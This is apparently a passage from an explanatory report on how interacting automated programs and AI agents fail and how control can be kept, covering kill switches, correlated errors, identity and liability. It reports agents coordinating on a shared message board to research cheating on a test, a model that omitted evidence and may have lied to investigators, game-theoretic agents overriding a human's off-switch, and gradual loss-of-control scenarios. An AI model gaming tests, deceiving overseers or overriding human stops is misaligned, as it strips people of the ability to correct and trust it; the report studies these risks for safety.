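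Researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that avoided such failures. In 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where crews combined the two styles that Perrow thought incompatible. They followed rank and the rulebook in routine work, but at busy moments authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had a duty to stop flights if he saw a danger. Crews also trained constantly and had several people check the same thing.

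Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found enough close calls to side mostly with Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off until an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

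Perrow's critics think he gave up on management too easily. Andrew Hopkins pointed out in 2001 that a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months before Three Mile Island, and that a better system for sharing warnings might have prevented the accident. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute because it gives no accident rate, so even forty years of safe operation at a plant wouldn't disprove it.

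Nancy Leveson and colleagues faulted both sides in 2009, partly for confusing reliability with safety. Every part of a system can do exactly what its specification requires while the whole system causes harm. The two booksellers' programs were reliable in this sense.

The Berkeley research is less reassuring about programs with separate owners. An aircraft carrier has a commander, a common purpose and a crew that trains together. AWS has something comparable, and Wikipedia's bot operators at least have a place to discuss disagreements. The trading firms of 2010 had no such shared organization, and neither do the operators of web crawlers. Perrow's theory fits these cases better, though it also suggests why they were not hopeless. A five-second pause in trading loosened the market's coupling, even though the market remained just as complex.

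### Could people manage without the system?

Recovery in all seven incidents depended on people who could still do some of the work or understand what had gone wrong. In 2010 some traders went back to trading by hand, and in 2025 AWS's engineers repaired the address records themselves. So far this evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

The investigation of the July attack is a less reassuring example. Investigators had so much text that they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although versions of the same model had produced roughly 5% of the activity they were investigating. According to MINT Research, the model omitted evidence and was overconfident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them. They still reached their main findings, but they reached some of them only after OpenAI supplied more data on their third visit.

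A human in charge must also be willing to overrule the machine. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2003, during the Iraq War, an American missile-defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

Kulveit and colleagues worry that skills could disappear before anyone notices the loss. If firms expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train people for it, which makes AI more likely to take it over. Kulveit and colleagues also note that even the worst governments have so far needed people, and eventually collapsed if they could not support basic human needs. If governments stop needing people, the drift scenario becomes much more plausible. None of the seven cases came close to testing this, because the institutions around the programs still depended on human work.

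### Can anyone afford a halt?

Suppose a halt costs *H*, a failure would cost *D*, and the chance that an alarm is real is *p*. If the halt would prevent the failure, it is worth its cost when

*p* × *D* > *H*.

If a failure would do a hundred times as much harm as a halt, stopping makes sense when the alarm has more than a 1% chance of being real. If people come to depend on the system so heavily that a halt would do fifty times as much harm as before, while the harm from a failure stays the same, they should wait until the chance is above 50%, when it may be too late to do much.

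In the cases that ended well, the halts caused little disruption. A market can easily stop for five seconds, and AWS could manage for days without its address programs. In Critch's story, however, when some people ask their governments to shut down the automated companies, the governments find that this would mean a civil war with the companies and the people who depend on them.

How much a party loses by stopping also depends on whether its rivals stop. When the exchange paused trading in 2010, the pause applied to everyone, so no trader lost ground to a rival. In Christiano's scenario, a country that slowed its AI industry alone would fall behind economically and militarily. Its leaders would still be physically able to stop, but they might have good reasons not to. Humans could lose control this way even if no machine rebelled and no programs interacted in unforeseen ways.

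### Do failures come together?

Societies cope better with accidents that happen one at a time. If one hospital's system fails, another hospital can take its patients, unless both use the same system. The Amazon outage disrupted thousands of companies that had little in common apart from a supplier.

A standard statistical formula shows how much protection large numbers lose in this way. If *n* agents make estimates whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging

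*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent estimates would. With a thousand agents and a modest correlation of 0.1, this comes to about 10. Adding another million agents would hardly change it, because the number can never exceed 1/*ρ*.

People may also fail to notice these failures. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that when agents share a design, they can all confidently reach the same wrong conclusion. A supervisor who compares their answers then finds nothing wrong, because the failure looks like genuine agreement.

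Correlation weakens both Drexler's hope that separate systems will check one another and Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that society can absorb each accident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how small disruptions could gradually weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. In Christiano's faster version, a local shock puts some automated systems in conditions they were not trained for, their failures enlarge the shock, and more systems fail. The mechanism is plausible, and the Amazon outage resembled a small version of it within one company. But people ended that outage in less than a day, and there has been no comparable cascade across a whole economy.

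### Could many agents act as one?

In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. In their sense, a group has collective agency if it behaves as though it had goals or abilities its members lack, as a termite colony does when it builds a mound that no termite could build alone. The July attack, 17 months later, could reasonably be considered such a case.

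The agents divided up the work and passed projects on to others when their time ran out. Some deliberately ended their own attempts to gather information for the rest. One agent organised a significant share of the cheating research, but it did not control the group. *AI: the swarm is here* describes this as coordination rather than an awakening. The group needed no central controller because a shared message board let hundreds of agents use what one had discovered.

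The group was also far from perfectly united, since its members sometimes duplicated work or got in one another's way. But they had an unusual amount in common, as most ran on the same internal OpenAI model, they faced the same kind of test, and they could all reach the message board. Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion are nearly the opposite. The attack therefore shows that running copies of a model in separate sandboxes isn't enough to make them independent. It is much weaker evidence about agents that run on different models and work for rival firms, although the vending-machine emails suggest that a shared interest in higher prices can lead some of those agents to cooperate too.

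## Ways to keep or regain control

An operator can switch off only its own programs. A platform, such as an exchange or a website, can act on every program that uses it, and a public authority may be able to see several platforms at once. Those with wider reach can deal with more of the interactions between programs, but their mistakes also do more harm.

### Kill switches and pre-trade limits

On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital was running new code on its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician had forgotten to copy the new code to one server, and nobody checked, according to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The old code on that server was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the feature that stopped it and never retested the code.

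The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* describes how a server that did not stop turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* (2013) puts the loss at $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

A kill switch lets an operator stop its own program at once. It could have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss if someone had used it in the first few minutes, but staff must first realise that they need it. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while orders kept going out, and made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it worked. A pre-trade limit doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time, because software checks each order before it reaches the market and blocks any that would take the firm past a preset amount.

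US law already required such limits. The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, and Mondaq explains that since 2011 brokers have had to guard against erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit and capital thresholds. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* adds that firms should have controls that halt a malfunctioning system. The European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function since 2018.

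It is hard to measure how many failures these rules have prevented, because when they block an order, there is no crash to count. A limit that is too low also blocks legitimate orders, which is most likely to happen on the busiest days.

Selling limits and kill switches do little when the problem comes from how different firms' programs interact. Suppose a hundred firms use similar programs and each may sell up to $50 million. Together they can sell $5 billion, which is more than the large fund sold in the flash crash of May 2010, without any firm exceeding its limit. If they all use their kill switches instead, buyers disappear, as they did in 2010.

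A company that runs several AI agents itself can also control how they communicate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, recommends considering forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In its example, a chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. With free text, the booking agent guesses and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If it received a form with the departure field empty, it would ask for the airport instead. Forms are less flexible, however, because they have no field for a problem their designer didn't expect.

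### Will agents wait for permission?

A kill switch is of little use if a program can get around it. Researchers call an AI agent corrigible if it will let a human approve, correct or stop it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether agents that are corrigible on their own remain so when they are together.

They started from a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human to decide. Acting is worth *u* to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows *u* but sometimes makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

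exp(*u*/*β*) / (1 + exp(*u*/*β*)).

The larger *β* is, the more often the human chooses wrongly. The agent doesn't know *u*, but believes that it follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the agent prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² / (2*β*).

If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. If it expects more, it acts without asking, and if it expects less, it switches itself off. Doubling only *σ* widens the range to ±2, because an unsure agent has more to learn from the human. Doubling only *β* narrows it to ±0.25, because the human's answer is less reliable.

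With two agents, much depends on how their effects combine. Suppose the effects simply add, so that both actions together are worth *u*₁ + *u*₂. The human then has four options, and chooses each with a probability proportional to its weight. The four weights add up to

1 + exp(*u*₁/*β*) + exp(*u*₂/*β*) + exp((*u*₁ + *u*₂)/*β*) = (1 + exp(*u*₁/*β*)) × (1 + exp(*u*₂/*β*)).

Because the sum splits into two factors, the human in effect decides about each agent separately. Agent 2's choice adds the same amount to all three of agent 1's options, so it can't change which one agent 1 prefers. An agent that would wait on its own therefore also waits when other such agents are present, and the proof works for any number of agents.

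This can fail if the combined effect of two actions differs even slightly from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose taking both actions adds an extra 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action alone will expect 0.55 from it when the other agent also acts. Because 0.55 is above 0.5, the agent no longer waits.

#### Two advertising campaigns

In the paper's main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the profit is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. With *σ* and *β* equal to 1, each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each agent would wait if the other were switched off.

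The table gives agent 1's expected profit, then agent 2's. Scrapping a campaign is worse for its agent in every case shown.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents are waiting, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then prefers to launch too, because that raises its expected payoff from 0.03 to 0.10. They end up overriding the manager, although each would expect about 0.4 if both waited. An agent that waits leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, so it launches first to prevent that.

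When agent 2 has launched, agent 1's launch changes the profit by 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂, which has a variance of 0.32. By the same formula, agent 1 would wait only if it expected this change to be 0.16 or less, but it expects 0.384. If the agents expected 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 0.48 and −0.48, the expected change would be only 0.08, and neither would respond to the other's launch by launching too. At least in this example, agents that agree more about each other's work are therefore easier to hold back.

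This is a proof about a model, not a test of real AI agents. In the model, the agents answer to a single manager, choose simultaneously, can't communicate and don't learn. The model also assumes that the agents can override the manager, which a company can try to prevent. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for many other ways of combining effects, but leave those results to a longer version of the paper.

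Where control matters most, the combined effect of many programs is probably rarely the sum of their separate effects. For example, when twenty power companies switch on their chargers at once, the damage to the grid differs from the total of what each would cause alone.

### Identities, logs and limits on a platform

A platform can block an operator's agents only if it knows which ones they are. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people. One person with many agents can get around a limit on each agent, or have the agents recommend one another. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

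In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose digital credentials that work like a driving licence. A marketplace might sign a statement that an agent has completed its past sales. The agent stores the statement and shows it to a buyer, who checks the signature and decides whether to trust the marketplace. To stop one person from posing as many, a platform could also require proof, such as an iris scan, that each account belongs to a different person.

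Some payment systems and trading venues can already identify automated actions. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks recognise when an agent made a purchase. EU trading venues must be able to identify which orders come from algorithms and which algorithm produced each one.

Identity checks reduce privacy and can shut out people who have no accepted credential. Cryptography can limit the loss of privacy, for example by letting an agent prove that it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget. Cancelling a credential is harder because, as Reid and colleagues note, without a central provider there is no reliable way to tell everyone that it is no longer valid. Short expiry dates help, but they work poorly for long-running agents. A central provider would solve this, but if it went offline or someone stole its keys, every platform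 that relied on it would be affected.

Logs help people find out what happened, as they did on Wikipedia. When agents belong to different companies, each company has only its own part of the record. A shared log can join the parts, with each company signing its entries so that nobody can change them later without being noticed. A signature shows that the company vouched for an entry, but not that the entry is true. Companies may also not want rivals to see what their agents do.

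Checking an agent's limits again just before it closes a deal can prevent failures that a log would only record. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Amazon's address program failed in a similar way in 2025 when it relied on an outdated check. Another remedy is a cooling-off period in which people can cancel the deal, but both remedies slow down trade.

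Platforms can also limit how often an agent acts or how much it spends, but it is hard to decide where to set the limit. As with web crawlers, a limit on each agent may not protect a platform from many agents that each stay under it. If the platform limits their total instead, it can shut out a newcomer that has done nothing wrong.

#### Different models

A platform could require a mix of models to reduce shared mistakes. The gain may be small, since models from different developers also make similar mistakes. Even if a mix halved the correlation between agents' errors from 0.1 to 0.05, any number of agents would be equivalent to at most 20 independent ones. A mix also means using some weaker models and doing more work to make the models compatible.

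### Walls around agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues propose partly separating markets in which agents trade from the rest of the economy. They call such a market a sandbox and describe it by how easily trouble can pass through its boundary. Agents might use their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. If the exchange allowed at most $1 million a day, a crash among the agents could draw no more than that from the ordinary economy each day through the exchange.

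A completely sealed market would be useless, because agents have to buy and sell things that people want. No single company controls the boundary, either. If most companies connect their agents directly to ordinary shops and banks, a careful company gains little by keeping its own agents apart. And if holders of the agents' currency expect the exchange to reach its limit, they may rush to cash out first, as depositors do in a bank run.

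Inside the market, automated monitors would watch for fraud and instability. A second set of programs could freeze suspicious accounts or deals, and people would handle the hardest cases. This system would be fast enough to stop some failures that humans would miss, but a faulty monitor could freeze many legitimate agents at once.

There is no evidence yet of how well these proposals work. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small trials, such as letting agents manage a university campus's electricity.

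In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) focus on the rules inside a system of interacting programs. They doubt that training and written instructions will reliably restrain capable agents, and want to make obeying the rules the most profitable choice. Their "governance graph" sets out who may act, what others can observe, what each action costs, and how to record and review evidence.

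The pricing simulations by Calvano and colleagues suggest how large a penalty would have to be. In these simulations, each seller earned 0.12 more per period at the monopoly price than under competition. If a monitor catches collusion in one period out of ten, the fine has to exceed 1.2, or more than five periods of competitive profit, to outweigh that gain. Recognising collusion is harder than setting the fine. A fine also changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent, or whoever sets it up, takes the cost into account.

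### What needs a public authority

A public register could supply the missing list of programs that affect one another. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators might revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and that the law could ban deals with unregistered agents. Such rules would give operators a strong reason to register, but they would burden small developers and be hard to enforce across borders.

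Wikipedia's bot approval process is a small working example of a register of programs. It made conflicts between bots easier to resolve but did not prevent the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot. A register of a thousand programs would contain 499,500 pairs, so someone would still have to decide which pairs to examine.

Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they identify several jobs that no company can do alone, such as issuing and cancelling identities for all agents on the open internet, or halting a failure that is spreading across several platforms. Companies also tend to keep what they learn from incidents to themselves, and a duty to report would help others avoid the same failure. The researchers found that few companies deliberately connect their agents yet, and expect shared safeguards to be much cheaper to build now than later.

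The clearest binding rules on interacting programs apply to particular industries. EU law requires kill functions, and it also requires trading venues to provide places where firms can test their algorithms and to be able to halt trading. After the 2010 flash crash, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single record of orders across US share markets, which gives the regulator a view that no exchange had at the time. Brokers have fought over the cost. The EU's AI Act is much broader, but it imposes duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems, and it is less clear who is responsible for what several systems do together.

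#### Halts that make matters worse

An authority that stops everything at once to contain a spreading failure can cause the panic it meant to prevent. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. It closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and China then abandoned it. The Chinese regulator concluded that traders had rushed to sell before the halt.

A central control can also fail by itself. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals and airlines. A switch that could stop every company's agents would be at least as dangerous if someone misused it.

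Requiring several bodies to agree before ordering a halt reduces the risk of false halts. Suppose three bodies each wrongly call for a halt on 1% of quiet days and miss 10% of real emergencies, and that their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can order a halt, false halts occur on about 3% of quiet days, and only one emergency in a thousand is missed. If two have to agree, false halts fall to about 0.03% of quiet days, but almost 3% of emergencies are missed. Agreement also takes time, and there may not be enough of it when programs act quickly.

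AI agents lack even the basic arrangements for halts across platforms. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had brought operators together to plan them. It is also unclear whether an operator that ordered a halt would be legally protected from claims by everyone it interrupted.

### Who answers for the harm?

Liability gives owners a reason to prevent failures. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that it sometimes can't be fully assigned when people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. They set four conditions for a fair division of responsibility:

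- Only those who helped cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 100%.

Suppose a loop has *n* members, and let *a* measure how independently its least autonomous AI agent forms beliefs and acts, from 0 to 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 1 − *a*. The shares can then add up to 100% only if

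*n* × (1 − *a*) ≥ 1.

In the trading firm example, the smallest loop has three members and *a* is 0.621. The members' shares of responsibility can add up to as much as 114%, so all of it can still be assigned. If *a* rises to 0.7, the shares can total at most 90%, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends mostly on the condition about foresight. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1% chance of hitting someone on the way home, and does. By this condition he can bear at most 1% of the responsibility, and there may be nobody to bear the rest. The conditions therefore conflict even without AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this by assuming that, below their threshold, the foresight of everyone involved adds up to at least 100%. Courts usually ask whether someone took an unreasonable risk, not whether the harm was likely. Morris was convicted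 although he had not intended the damage his worm did.

The researchers also checked their formula on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent. The theorem covers only loops that include a person and whose effects die down, so it doesn't cover the booksellers' price spiral. The theorem also implies that responsibility is easier to assign in larger loops, since more members can share it, although investigators may find such loops harder to untangle.

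The paper is more convincing as an argument against insisting on separate shares. Under joint and several liability, which many legal systems already use, a victim can claim the full amount from any one of the parties that together caused a harm. If three firms cause $9 million of damage and two are bankrupt, the third pays everything. This protects the victim but can be hard on a firm that played a minor part, and it may discourage cautious firms from taking part. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single entity, somewhat like a company. The entity would need money or insurance to pay for harm, and someone would have to work out which agents belonged to it. In the Wikidata overload, nobody knew how many operators had contributed.
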